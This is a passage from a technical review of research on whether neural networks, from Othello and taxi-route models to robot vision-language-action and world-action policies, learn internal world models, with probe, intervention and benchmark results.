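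The routine of the task could also help the probe. A gripper that has just closed on a bowl will usually lift it, so much of the next 30 steps can be predicted from the stage of the task. A transition model would also have to predict the results of other movements correctly, but these recordings contain only the movement the robot made. The researchers could not test whether OpenVLA uses the information, because averaging over the picture ruled out interventions. Their evidence therefore reaches only the first level.

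Jeong, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, define a test that covers movements the robot does not make. Let $x$ be the state of the world, $u$ a possible sequence of actions, $F_u(x)$ the state that would result, and $\psi$ some quantity of interest, such as the height of the gripper. The activations $\lambda(x)$ pass if there is a probe direction $\gamma(u)$ for each action sequence such that

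$$\psi(F_u(x)) = \lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(u)$$

They prove that, for a broad class of physical systems, representations can satisfy this arbitrarily closely. They also report that linear probes of this kind were competitive with much more flexible ones in OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA.

Even passing this test doesn't guarantee that the network contains a transition model. Suppose the gripper is at height $p$, a movement raises it by $u$, and the activations hold only $p$ and the constant 1. The probe direction $(1, u)$ then gives the correct new height, $p + u$, for every possible movement, but the probe adds the effect of the movement itself.

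### Better controls for robot policies

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studies MolmoBot, a policy for picking up and placing objects. The positions of the arm and the target normally change together, but in a simulator the researchers could teleport either one while leaving the other in place. Linear probes tested in unfamiliar houses had an $R^2$ of 0.92 for the gripper's position and 0.75 for the target's.

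They also trained a probe to detect contact with the target. It was 91.3% accurate on ordinary runs and stayed well above chance when they moved the object to cause an early touch or a slip. A probe for the stage of the task did worse. When the researchers froze the arm while it was reaching for the object, the probe's reading shifted towards "grasp", and the policy became more likely to close the gripper. MolmoBot apparently infers the stage partly from its own movement. A test on ordinary runs could easily have missed this.

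Other researchers have changed what robots do by editing their activations. According to *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), earlier studies altered the speed and height of movements this way. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, ran a larger intervention with unusually good controls. They recorded a policy's activations during one task, then wrote them into the same policy while it ran in a different scene with a different instruction. The policy might adapt to the new scene if it represented the task in terms of objects, but would repeat the old path if it stored movements.

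They tested five vision-language-action models and a simpler policy that takes no instructions. One widely used model, $\pi_{0.5}$, did the old task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The rate was above 96% in two others, but only 52% and 57% in the remaining two. A real arm running $\pi_{0.5}$ did the injected task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With no injection or a random change of the same size, it did that task in only one of 97 trials.

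The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials with injection, the arm went to the old position and closed on empty air or on whatever block was there.

Grant and colleagues conclude that these policies store movements tied to fixed coordinates. This could help explain why a robot that reliably puts soup in a basket drops it on the floor when somebody moves the basket five centimetres. However, on $\pi_{0.5}$ they overwrote activations in only two late layers, out of 18, in the part of the network that generates movements. Activations so close to the output may encode little more than the movement commands, and replaying them would repeat the old path even if earlier layers had tracked the objects. Without the injected activations, the same arm went to the displaced object. The experiment therefore shows what the late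 layers control, but not that the policy lacks a representation of objects.

The same study contains an example of information that is present but poorly used. In every model that takes instructions, a linear probe could identify the type of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet when $\pi_{0.5}$ was told *not* to do a task, it did it anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

### What this means for Brooks

The blind navigator and the Sokoban player support Brooks's advice not to build central models into robots, since rewards alone produced a map in one and a plan in the other. But they are evidence against his more radical claim that representations are the wrong unit of abstraction. The Sokoban network is most usefully described in terms of routes, walls and targets, and researchers used this description to work out which weights to change so that it could solve larger puzzles.

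The Sokoban network's method also resembles the way activation spread through Toto's map from the destination to the robot, although Matarić designed that map and the network learned its routes. The routes count as an implicit world model, but they are close to an explicit one in form because they occupy identifiable channels that other parts of the network use.

Both agents also had tasks that Clark and Toribio would call representation-hungry, because the navigator could not sense the walls it had passed and the Sokoban player had to allow for the effects of pushes many moves ahead. When Wijmans and colleagues repeated their floor-plan test on a navigator with a depth camera, the trained memory did slightly worse than an untrained one by the overlap score (40.1% against 42.9%) but better by another measure of accuracy (61.8% against 53.1%). They suspect that an agent that can see has easier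 solutions available and so less need to learn a map. Brooks would have expected this, because such an agent can use the world as its own model. It might still keep a sparser map, such as a graph of connected places like Toto's, which a test for detailed floor plans could miss.

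## Testing whether predictions extend to new problems

Researchers use probes and interventions to look for a world model inside a network. They can also check whether the network's outputs are consistent with a single world. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to networks trained to predict taxi routes through Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks proposed was legal, and some networks nearly always found the shortest route. But a street map drawn from one network's routes contained roads that could not exist, and the networks that were best at finding short routes got lost after a few detours.

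### A street with four junctions

Suppose four junctions, A, B, C and D, lie from west to east along one street, and every trip starts at A. A car can only go east from A and only west from D, but it can go either way from B or C. A network receives lists of moves, such as "east, east, west", and learns to predict the next move.

The usual check is whether the network's top prediction is a legal move. A network could pass by starting with "east" and then always predicting a turn back, since a car can always return to the junction it has just left. It would score 100% without any information about where the car is. Vafa and colleagues give a similar example from a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high. Picking columns at random gives a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

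They propose two tests that are harder to pass. The compression test takes two histories that end in the same place and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The histories "east" and "east, east, west" both end at B. The network that always turns back predicts "west" after the first and "east" after the second, so it fails.

The distinction test checks whether the network distinguishes histories that end in different places. The history "east" ends at B, and "east, east" ends at C. Both junctions allow east and west, so the next move alone cannot separate them, but the next two moves can. "East, east" is legal from B but would take a car at C off the end of the street. The network that always turns back predicts "west, east, west" after either history, so it fails this test too.

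To score a real network, let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations it accepts after history $s$, where accepting a continuation means giving every move in it a probability above some threshold, usually 1%. The tests look at the shortest members of

$$L(s_1) \setminus L(s_2)$$

which are the continuations the network accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. If both histories end in the same place, there should be none, and the compression score is the share of pairs for which this is true. If they end in different places, recall is the share of the truly distinguishing continuations that the network treats as distinguishing, and precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that are real.

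### The map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues took the start and end points of real taxi rides and a map with 4,580 junctions and 9,846 streets. They turned each trip into a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One set of trips followed the shortest paths, another followed the shortest paths after random changes to street lengths that imitated traffic, and a third followed random paths. The networks had up to 1.5 billion parameters.

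| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe for current junction | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100% | 92% | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The researchers drew the map from 6,400 trips sampled from the network trained on random walks. They kept the real junctions, used real streets wherever they could, and added others where the network's directions required them. The map still had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. Random mistakes do not explain these impossible streets, because a map drawn from correct routes with mistakes added at the network's own error rate was much closer to the real one.

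To test detours, the researchers replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The network trained on shortest paths produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, 69% with 1% of turns replaced, and 8% with 10% replaced. Like Herbert's rules for doorways, this network's competence was fitted to one kind of task. The network trained on random walks still produced valid routes 97% of the time with half its turns replaced, so its impossible map did less harm than the picture suggests.

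The threshold may also explain some of the low scores. A network trained on shortest paths has no examples of drivers taking legal but pointless turns, so giving such a turn a probability below 1% predicts drivers well and doesn't show that the network represents the streets incorrectly. The detour results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a threshold.

Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on championship games did badly on both tests and failed as soon as the researchers introduced detours. A network trained on random legal games did well on both tests, and its play stayed almost entirely legal despite detours. Other researchers had already decoded this second network's internal board. In both domains, varied training data produced a more coherent model than expert examples did.

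### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler worked out in the early 17th century that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits has also learned something like Newton's law.

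The training data contained the coordinates of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, recorded at intervals of a week or six months. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next coordinates. Its predictions for new solar systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, and it could continue an orbit accurately for many steps.

They then applied what they call an inductive bias probe. Despite the name, it does not read activations. It gives the network a few examples of a new task and examines how the network extends them to other cases. On the four-junction street, an investigator could toss a coin to label each junction 0 or 1, train the network further on a small set $D$ of histories with the labels of their final junctions, and ask it to label new histories. Let $\hat{m}_D(x)$ be the label it gives to history $x$, and $\phi(x)$ the junction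 where $x$ ends. Repeating this with many sets of labels gives two probabilities:

$$P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) = \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$P\big(\hat{m}_D(x) \neq \hat{m}_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

A network that relies on the car's location will give the same label to all histories that end at B, so the first probability will be high. It will also give B and C different labels about as often as the coin does. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 0 means no information about the state and 1 means perfect performance.

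For the planets, the new tasks were to compute simple functions of the masses, relative positions and velocities, which determine what happens next in Newtonian mechanics. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

A more concrete task was to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law makes it proportional to

$$\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

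where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun and $r$ is the distance between them. After further training on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. The researchers also trained it on forces from thousands of other systems and used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which ignores both the sun and the distance. A simple method given the true masses and distances led to Newton's law every time.

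The strange formulas show that the predictions were bad in different ways for different samples, but they need not correspond to anything the network computes. The comparison was also not quite fair, because a planet's mass hardly affects its orbit and the network received only coordinates. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by including two true forces from every test orbit in the training data, so that only distance changed. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies drawn from the same range of masses, and the results were still poor.

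### Othello again

The four-junction street is a version of another of their tests, in which networks tracked a position on a line of two to five places. Several types of network did well on the shortest lines, but all did worse as the lines got longer. On Othello, a transformer whose top move was legal 99.9% of the time scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. Learning Othello had improved neither score, since an untrained transformer given the same examples scored 0.71 and 0.84.

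Coin-toss labels are a harsh test for Othello, because two boards that differ by a single disc may need different labels. A network that represents each square and generalises between similar boards would tend to give both the same label. That would not explain why the tested network gave different labels to identical boards. Learning Othello helped on more natural questions. The trained transformer identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one.

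The networks were more likely to confuse different boards if those boards had the same legal moves. On the four-junction street, this would mean treating B and C as the same. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks to output the whole board, and when the output was wrong, it often had exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Training to predict the next move had apparently led these networks to rely most on the parts of the board that matter for that task.

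### Changing the training

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure on orbits and made three changes to the training.

The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols, and this encoding did not indicate that neighbouring symbols stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that a linear probe of the trained network could recover a coordinate from its symbol with an $R^2$ of only 0.86. A circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud in the recovered coordinates, which made them a poor basis for calculating distances. They therefore gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

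This caused small errors to build up when a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the networks much more stable. With both changes, they predicted orbits better than networks that used symbols, but Newtonian forces still did not appear clearly in their activations.

The change that made the difference was to limit how much of the past a network could use. Newton's law needs only the last two positions. If $\vec{r}_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $GM$ is the strength of the sun's gravity, the next position is approximately

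$$\vec{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_i - \vec{r}_{i-1} - GM\,\frac{\vec{r}_i}{|\vec{r}_i|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of the sun. A network with only two positions has to compute something like that last term. A network with a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Linear probes found what this reasoning predicts:

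| Past positions available | $R^2$ for forces | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The networks with longer histories also made smaller errors, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour Kepler's solution over Newton's.

The fix depends on simpler data than the original study used. Every planet orbited the same star, so two positions were enough. In the earlier study, the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten, and a network would have needed at least a third position to tell how strongly a star was pulling. Liu and colleagues also used probes rather than new tasks. They suggest that a network with Newtonian forces would cope better with unfamiliar situations, but present this as speculation.

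### When another model predicts as well

In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work, Ziming Liu argues more broadly that world models are not unique, and that a network that fits ellipses has a good one for the single task it was given. People can predict where a ball will go without Newton's equations. He expects a wider range of tasks to favour Newton's laws, because fitting ellipses doesn't help predict chaotic motion.

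This is a good reply to the force test, which tested for one particular theory. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) makes a related point more formally, defining a model's states by what the model has to predict. An agent that must plan may need different states from a network that only has to predict how a fixed policy behaves. In championship Othello, for example, two openings that lead to the same board may be typical of players with different styles. A network trained to predict those players' moves could correctly treat the two histories differently.

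The reply fails when the past is irrelevant. Chen and Glasserman (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?*, trained networks on a simulated order book, the list of offers to buy and sell that a stock exchange keeps. Every legal order in the simulation was equally likely, whatever had happened before. The networks generated valid sequences 95 to 99% of the time, but their compression scores were only 42 to 61%. A simple table of which orders had followed each state in the training data scored 99.9%, so the data did not cause the networks' low scores.

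In one example, two histories led to the same order book, but a network gave the same buy order a probability of 28% after one history and 0.2% after the other. A trader using its forecasts would see patterns that did not exist. Most errors were much smaller. For the better of the two networks trained on random sequences, forecasts of the next order differed between such histories by an average of 0.06, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. The average difference was 0.16 for forecasts of the next three orders.

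### Larger models

All these networks were small and learned a single domain, so they may not be representative of large language models. Chen and Glasserman got similar results with 86 million and 1.5 billion parameters, so size alone did not solve the problem within that range. Vafa and colleagues gave three large models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the orbits of five planets with about 2% of the force values filled in. Most of the models' predictions for the missing values were poor, but the researchers did not tell them in the prompt that the numbers were forces.

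Tests from 2026 let models experiment and reason before they answer. In *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent investigates a simulated world with altered physics, such as gravity that weakens at an unusual rate or invisible particles. The agent proposes experiments, receives the resulting trajectories, and then submits an explanation and a program that implements the law. The best of eleven frontier models passed half of the 22 worlds, and the models consistently failed in worlds where they had to uncover something hidden.

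*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) scored fourteen models separately on how well their formulas fitted the data and how much of a hidden law they recovered. On atmospheric carbon dioxide data, GPT-5.5 fitted the data better than the reference solution but recovered only the long-term trend. On a problem about how glass bends light, it recovered the whole law but fitted the data worse than the reference. All fourteen models found the textbook form of a law about how liquids absorb light, but none found the test's complete law, which had additional parts.

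In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha describes a test closer to Kepler's own problem. He gave ChatGPT Pro about 15,000 simulated observations of the sky and told it that they came from an electronics experiment. After 67 minutes, it had reached the equivalent of planets moving in circles around the sun, but not ellipses. This was a single informal trial, and Panchekha says he may have made it too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere.

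These results date quickly, and the benchmarks test something slightly different from the tests on small networks. A model that writes a program to simulate an unfamiliar world has built an explicit transition model for that task, whether or not its own activations contain one. The benchmarks measure how often it can do this. Checking whether the model's ordinary predictions are consistent with each other would require something like the compression test, and the 2024 study's results for large models are now old. In that study, GPT-4 solved every seating puzzle but scored only 21% on compression.

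### Correct boards and illegal moves

The taxi network trained on shortest paths had a probe accuracy of 91% but a compression score of 10%. Chess is an even clearer case of information that a probe can find but the network does not reliably use. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games, then played them against a program that chose the legal moves most likely to lead to an illegal reply.

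The networks with the most training data had made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests. One of them, trained on ten million random games, still made an illegal move in 97% of games against this opponent. Another, trained on 16 million human games, did so in just under 40% of games that began with familiar openings and 86% of those that began with 60 random moves.

Balogh and Jelasity also chose moves that would mislead a linear probe for the board. When these moves led the same two networks into illegal replies, the reply was also illegal on the board that the probe read from their activations more than 80% of the time. The networks therefore usually made the mistake even though their activations contained the correct information. However, the probe read only the last layer, after most of the computation. The successful edits to Othello-GPT began in earlier layers, so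 the chess networks might use a board representation that this probe could not detect.

Tests of outputs cannot fail because the investigator chose the wrong labels, as the first linear probes of Othello-GPT did. The compression test only needs to establish that two histories lead to the same state, however the network represents it. But if the network fails, the investigator still has to examine its internal activations to learn whether it lacks the information or doesn't use it. The investigator also has to know the true state and which continuations are legal. This is easy for chess and possible for routes through Manhattan, but nobody has a list of states and legal continuations for a robot working in a kitchen.

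## Robot policies trained with and without prediction

Robotics researchers train policies that predict the future and policies that don't, give both the same tasks, and compare success rates. They use this method because success is easy to measure even in a kitchen, where they can count how often a robot gets a cup onto a shelf.

These comparisons bear on three claims that people often treat as one: that learning to predict improves a policy, that predicting while acting also helps, and that the predictions must come from a separate model. The third claim is the most demanding. A policy could learn from prediction during training and never predict again, or it could use a single network both to predict and to act.

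### From a picture to a movement

A vision-language-action model starts from a network already trained on images and text from the web. For *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a typical one. Its vision-language network turns the camera image and the instruction into lists of vectors. A second network, the action expert, takes these lists as input and produces a chunk, a short sequence of movements.

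The action expert makes each chunk by starting from random numbers and gradually removing the noise, a method called flow matching. During training, a recorded chunk $a_1$ is mixed with random noise $a_0$ in a proportion set by $\tau$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$a_\tau = \tau a_1 + (1-\tau)\,a_0$$

The network receives the mixture and learns to output $a_1 - a_0$, the change from the noise to the recorded movement. If the chunk is a single movement of 3 centimetres and the noise is −1, the mixture halfway along is 1 and the correct output is 4. On the robot, the action expert starts from −1 and adds a quarter of its output at each of four steps, reaching 0, 1, 2 and then 3.

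Flow matching suits tasks with more than one good solution. If people sometimes reached around a bottle on the left and sometimes on the right, a network that learned only the average movement would hit the bottle. A network trained with flow matching can take either route, depending on the noise it starts from.

This training does not require a policy to predict what the scene will look like afterwards. A policy might still learn something about that, which the probes of OpenVLA were meant to test.

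### Predicting the pictures as well

A world-action model usually starts from a network that generates video. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines the two kinds of policy largely by their starting points. The best-known world-action model is DreamZero, which Ye, Ge and colleagues built at NVIDIA from a video generator with 14 billion parameters (*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, 2026).

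They argue that a robot can learn what to do from images and text, but not how to move. A vision-language-action model can take a Coke can to a picture of Taylor Swift because it learned her face from web data and how to move a can from robot data. It can't untie a shoelace if its robot data didn't include that skill. Video shows how things move, so a network trained on it may already have much of the missing knowledge about movement.

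DreamZero predicts the coming video and the robot's movements together. Leaving out the readings from the robot's joints, the probability it learns can be split into two parts:

$$\pi(o_{\text{next}}, a \mid o_{\text{past}}, c) = \pi(o_{\text{next}} \mid o_{\text{past}}, c)\;\pi(a \mid o_{\text{past}}, o_{\text{next}})$$

Here $o$ stands for camera images, $a$ for movements and $c$ for the instruction. The first part on the right predicts the video. The second, called inverse dynamics, gives the movements that would produce that video. One network learns both by removing noise from the video and the movements at the same time. Each chunk covers 1.6 seconds. Once the robot has moved, real images replace the predicted ones in the network's memory, so errors don't build up as they did when networks continued orbits from their own predictions.

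DreamZero starts from an instruction and predicts a video of the robot carrying it out, so it is not quite a transition model, which would start from an action. It cannot directly predict what would happen if the gripper closed too early. Ye and colleagues draw the same distinction and consider DreamZero's approach an advantage, because a robot with a true transition model has to search through possible actions before choosing one.

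Even without a search, generating video is slow. On one processor, the first version of DreamZero needed about 5.7 seconds per chunk. Ye and colleagues cut this to 150 milliseconds, or about seven chunks a second, using two NVIDIA GB200 processors. Vision-language-action models can exceed 20 a second on consumer hardware.

### Replace or merge

Jim Fan, one of DreamZero's project leaders, has made the boldest case for prediction. At Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), an event for founders and researchers on 20 April, he argued that world-action models are already replacing vision-language-action models, according to Sugi's summary in *VLAs are dead, long live World Action Models* (2026). Fan also posted an image of a world-action model standing at the grave of a vision-language-action model, according to DoNews' *世界模型* (2026), a Chinese column on the dispute.

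Guo Yandong, founder of the Chinese robotics company AI² Robotics, disagrees. DoNews quotes him as saying that the two do not conflict at all and belong to the same technical line, and that longer tasks call for using them together or merging them. His company's AlphaBrain, released in May 2026, puts prediction inside a vision-language-action model. The column describes this as the more common approach in China and points out that the more ambitious one suits NVIDIA's business of selling computing power.

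In another objection in the column, Wang Zhongyuan, who heads the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, says that a video generator will show pigs flying alongside an aeroplane because its training data include science fiction and it was not built to reproduce physical laws. This is a fair warning about relying on realistic pictures, but experiments are needed to determine whether such a network helps a robot.

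### DreamZero's results

Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings of people remotely operating a two-armed AgiBot robot in 22 places, including homes, shops and offices. They trained a separate version on public data from a one-armed Franka robot. They compared DreamZero with two vision-language-action models, $\pi_{0.5}$ and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6, both already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data. All tests took place in new surroundings with new objects. The scores are average task progress, which gives credit for partly finished tasks.

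| Test | Trials per policy | DreamZero | Best vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot, tasks in the training data | 80 | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| AgiBot, new tasks | 80 | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| Franka, new tasks | 40 | 49% | 33% |

The new tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. The other models often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction, which earned them partial credit. Complete successes were rarer for all the models. On the Franka's new tasks, DreamZero succeeded in nine of 40 trials (22.5%), compared with five for GR00T and three for $\pi_{0.5}$.

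The gap shrank when the researchers gave each policy further training on a single task. DreamZero was then clearly ahead at packing fruit, but about level with the best alternatives at folding shirts and clearing a table.

These results are good evidence for DreamZero as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of prediction, because the policies also started from different networks that had already been trained on different data. Size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a 14-billion-parameter vision-language-action model trained on the same recordings made no progress on easy tasks where a briefly trained DreamZero reached 50%. But starting from a video generator might have helped DreamZero even if it had then stopped predicting frames.

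Ye and colleagues also gave DreamZero 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks. The video included no record of robot movements, so it could train only the model's video prediction. Average progress on those tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. When they instead used 20 minutes of video from a different robot, it rose to 55.4%. However, the standard errors are large, at 8 to 10 points on each score.

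There are also hints about the role of prediction while the robot is acting. Most of DreamZero's failures began with a bad predicted video, which the robot then followed accurately. But the video does not need to be clear. A faster version learned to choose movements while the video was still mostly noise. It made 74% progress at clearing a table, compared with 83% for the slower version, a difference within the margin of error.

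### Learning from video but acting without it

If a blurred prediction of the future is nearly good enough, a policy might be able to skip the prediction. *Fast-WAM* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four versions of a policy built from a video generator with 5 billion parameters and an action expert with 1 billion.

Fast-WAM learns to predict video and movements together, but its action expert has no access to future frames, even during training. On the robot, the video network processes the current image once and passes its activations to the action expert. Two other versions predict the future when they act. One generates video and movements together, as DreamZero does, and the other generates the video first. A third version is identical to Fast-WAM but is not trained to predict video.

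The researchers tested the policies on two sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO and RoboTwin. They ran 2,000 trials across 40 LIBERO tasks. On RoboTwin, which has two-armed tasks, they ran 100 trials per task in each of two settings.

| Version | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Generates video and movements together | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Generates video first | 98.0% | 91.3% |
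| No video training | 93.5% | 83.8% |

Skipping video prediction before acting made little difference, but removing the video training lowered scores by 4 points on LIBERO and 8 on RoboTwin. The contrast was greater when a real robot folded towels, where the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM, which skips the prediction, took 190 milliseconds per chunk of actions, compared with 810 for the version that generated video first.

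This is much cleaner evidence than the DreamZero comparison that learning to predict helps, because only the training goal changed. It also suggests that predicting while acting adds little on average, but there are large differences between tasks, and prediction seems to help with some movements and interfere with others. In RoboTwin's plain scenes, Fast-WAM pressed a stapler in 90% of trials, while the two versions that generated video did so in 52% and 50%. Those two versions were better at moving a stapler onto a pad, succeeding in 85% and 89% of trials compared with Fast-WAM's 77%.

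The best policy at folding towels was $\pi_{0.5}$, which is outside this family and generates no video. It had already trained on a large amount of other robot data. Without that training, it did much worse than the three versions that had trained on video. Earlier training on robot data can apparently make up for a lack of video prediction, at least on this task.

### Unfamiliar tasks

Yuan and colleagues tested their policies on the kinds of task used in training. Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, tested policies in places that were not in the training data. They used DROID, a collection of 95,000 recordings of Franka arms in 564 scenes, to train two policies, one with Fast-WAM's design and one that generates video first.

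The three simulated tasks were putting a cube in a bowl, a can in a mug and a banana in a bin. Each policy had 20 attempts at each task with each of two settings for how often it replanned, or 120 in all. On a real arm, each policy had 20 attempts at putting three blocks in a bowl, moving a pen from a cup to the table, and folding a towel. The table includes a third design, iWAM.

| Policy | Simulator (120 trials) | Real robot (60 trials) |
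|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 9.2% | 13.3% |
| Generates video first | 96.7% | 80.0% |
| iWAM | 91.7% | 85.0% |

Fast-WAM never got the cube into the bowl or the can into the mug. It put at least one block in the bowl in 80% of attempts but never all three. Sometimes it picked up objects unrelated to the instruction, or stopped trying to pick up the right one after a missed grasp.

When Kapoor and colleagues trained both designs on LIBERO, skipping video generation again made little difference on familiar tasks. Fast-WAM scored 96.9%, and the version that generated video first scored 97.9%. When they changed the objects, positions, wording or goals, the averages fell to 44.5% and 51.6%. Training the video network before the action expert, instead of together with it, narrowed that gap to about 3 points. The severe failure was therefore specific to DROID, where the recordings were more varied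 and the test scenes were entirely new.

In the same simulator, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 65% of its attempts without generating any prediction of the future, so direct mapping can work in new places. Fast-WAM's particular problem may be that its action expert did not learn to use the video network's knowledge. However, $\pi_{0.5}$ was trained on much more robot data.

### A future without the picture

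Kapoor and colleagues designed iWAM to keep the advantage of prediction without having to generate video. It relies on flow matching being reversible. Each set of starting noise leads to one particular video, so each video can be traced back to the noise that would have produced it.

The video network learns to turn noise into video, or video back into noise, in a single step. During the action expert's training, the network turns a recorded video back into noise, then takes one step forward again. The action expert receives the activations from that forward step and learns the movements that go with the recording. On the robot there is no recording, so the network starts from random noise, takes one step forward and passes on its activations without finishing a picture.

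Matching the noise to the recording was essential in the DROID simulator, where a version trained with random noise succeeded in less than 3% of trials. With random noise, the activations might represent a future in which the gripper approaches from the left, while the recorded movements approach from the right. The random-noise version worked as well as the others on LIBERO, where people had done each task in much the same way.

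iWAM took about a sixth as long as generating the video, though it was slower than Fast-WAM. Its success suggests that a policy needs some information about one particular future when it acts, at least in unfamiliar places with limited robot data, but does not need to see that future in detail. This would make the prediction implicit, since it exists only in activations that the action expert uses.

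### Four ways to add prediction

Ma and colleagues approached the question from the other side, by adding prediction to a vision-language-action model. Their policies don't generate pictures. They predict how another network, DINOv3, would describe the camera images 4, 8, 12 and 16 steps later. If $z$ is the real description and $\hat{z}$ the predicted one, training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{action}} + 0.1\,\big(1 - \cos(\hat{z}, z)\big)$$

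where $L_{\text{action}}$ is the usual error in the movements. The second term is zero when the two descriptions point in the same direction. The four designs differ in where the prediction happens:

- *Alignment* trains the vision-language network's own activations to predict the future, and drops the predictor once training is over.
- *Queries* add 16 extra vectors to the network's input, which collect information about the future for the action expert to read.
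- A *future expert* is a parallel network that makes the prediction, and the action expert reads its activations at every layer.
- An *external predictor* is a separate network that hands the action expert only its finished prediction.

The last two are explicit world models in the sense used here, or at least explicit predictors, because the rest of the policy uses the output of a separate component. Alignment can produce only an implicit world model.

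The researchers compared all four with the same policy trained on actions alone. LIBERO-Plus changes features of LIBERO's tasks, such as the camera angle, lighting and wording. In DOMINO, the objects move.

| Test | Trials | Actions only | Alignment | Queries | Future expert | External predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 2,000 | 96.7% | 98.6% | 97.6% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 10,030 | 71.8% | 74.1% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 74.7% |
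| RoboTwin, plain scenes | 5,000 | 52.3% | 62.3% | 64.7% | 62.6% | 60.7% |
| RoboTwin, altered scenes | 5,000 | 12.7% | 14.8% | 12.6% | 14.0% | 11.8% |
| DOMINO | 3,500 | 10.6% | 11.9% | 13.5% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Real robot | 160 | 45.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% | 73.8% | 67.5% |
| Time per chunk | | 103 ms | 103 ms | 105 ms | 136 ms | 119 ms |

Prediction helped in most cases, and Alignment helped without slowing the robot. This supports Yuan and colleagues' finding that much of prediction's benefit comes from training. In RoboTwin's plain scenes, the gains were 6 to 9 points on short tasks and 17 to 26 points on long ones.

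The future expert also adds a network and an extra view of the current scene, which could have helped on their own. Ma and colleagues tested this on LIBERO-Plus, where the future expert raised the policy's score from 71.8% to 76.2%. With the same additions but no prediction, the policy scored 73.6%, and when it learned to describe the present instead of the future, it scored 74.0%. Predicting the future therefore accounted for only about half of the improvement. The full improvement held up when they repeated the training with different random seeds.

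The advantage of a dedicated component was clearest with moving objects. On a real robot, the policy trained on actions alone picked up a moving tomato in 37.5% of 40 attempts, compared with 47.5% for Alignment and 75% for the future expert. An outfielder can catch a ball by continually adjusting to what is in view, but these policies carry out a chunk of movements between observations, so they may need prediction more. A policy that used new observations more often might gain less from it.

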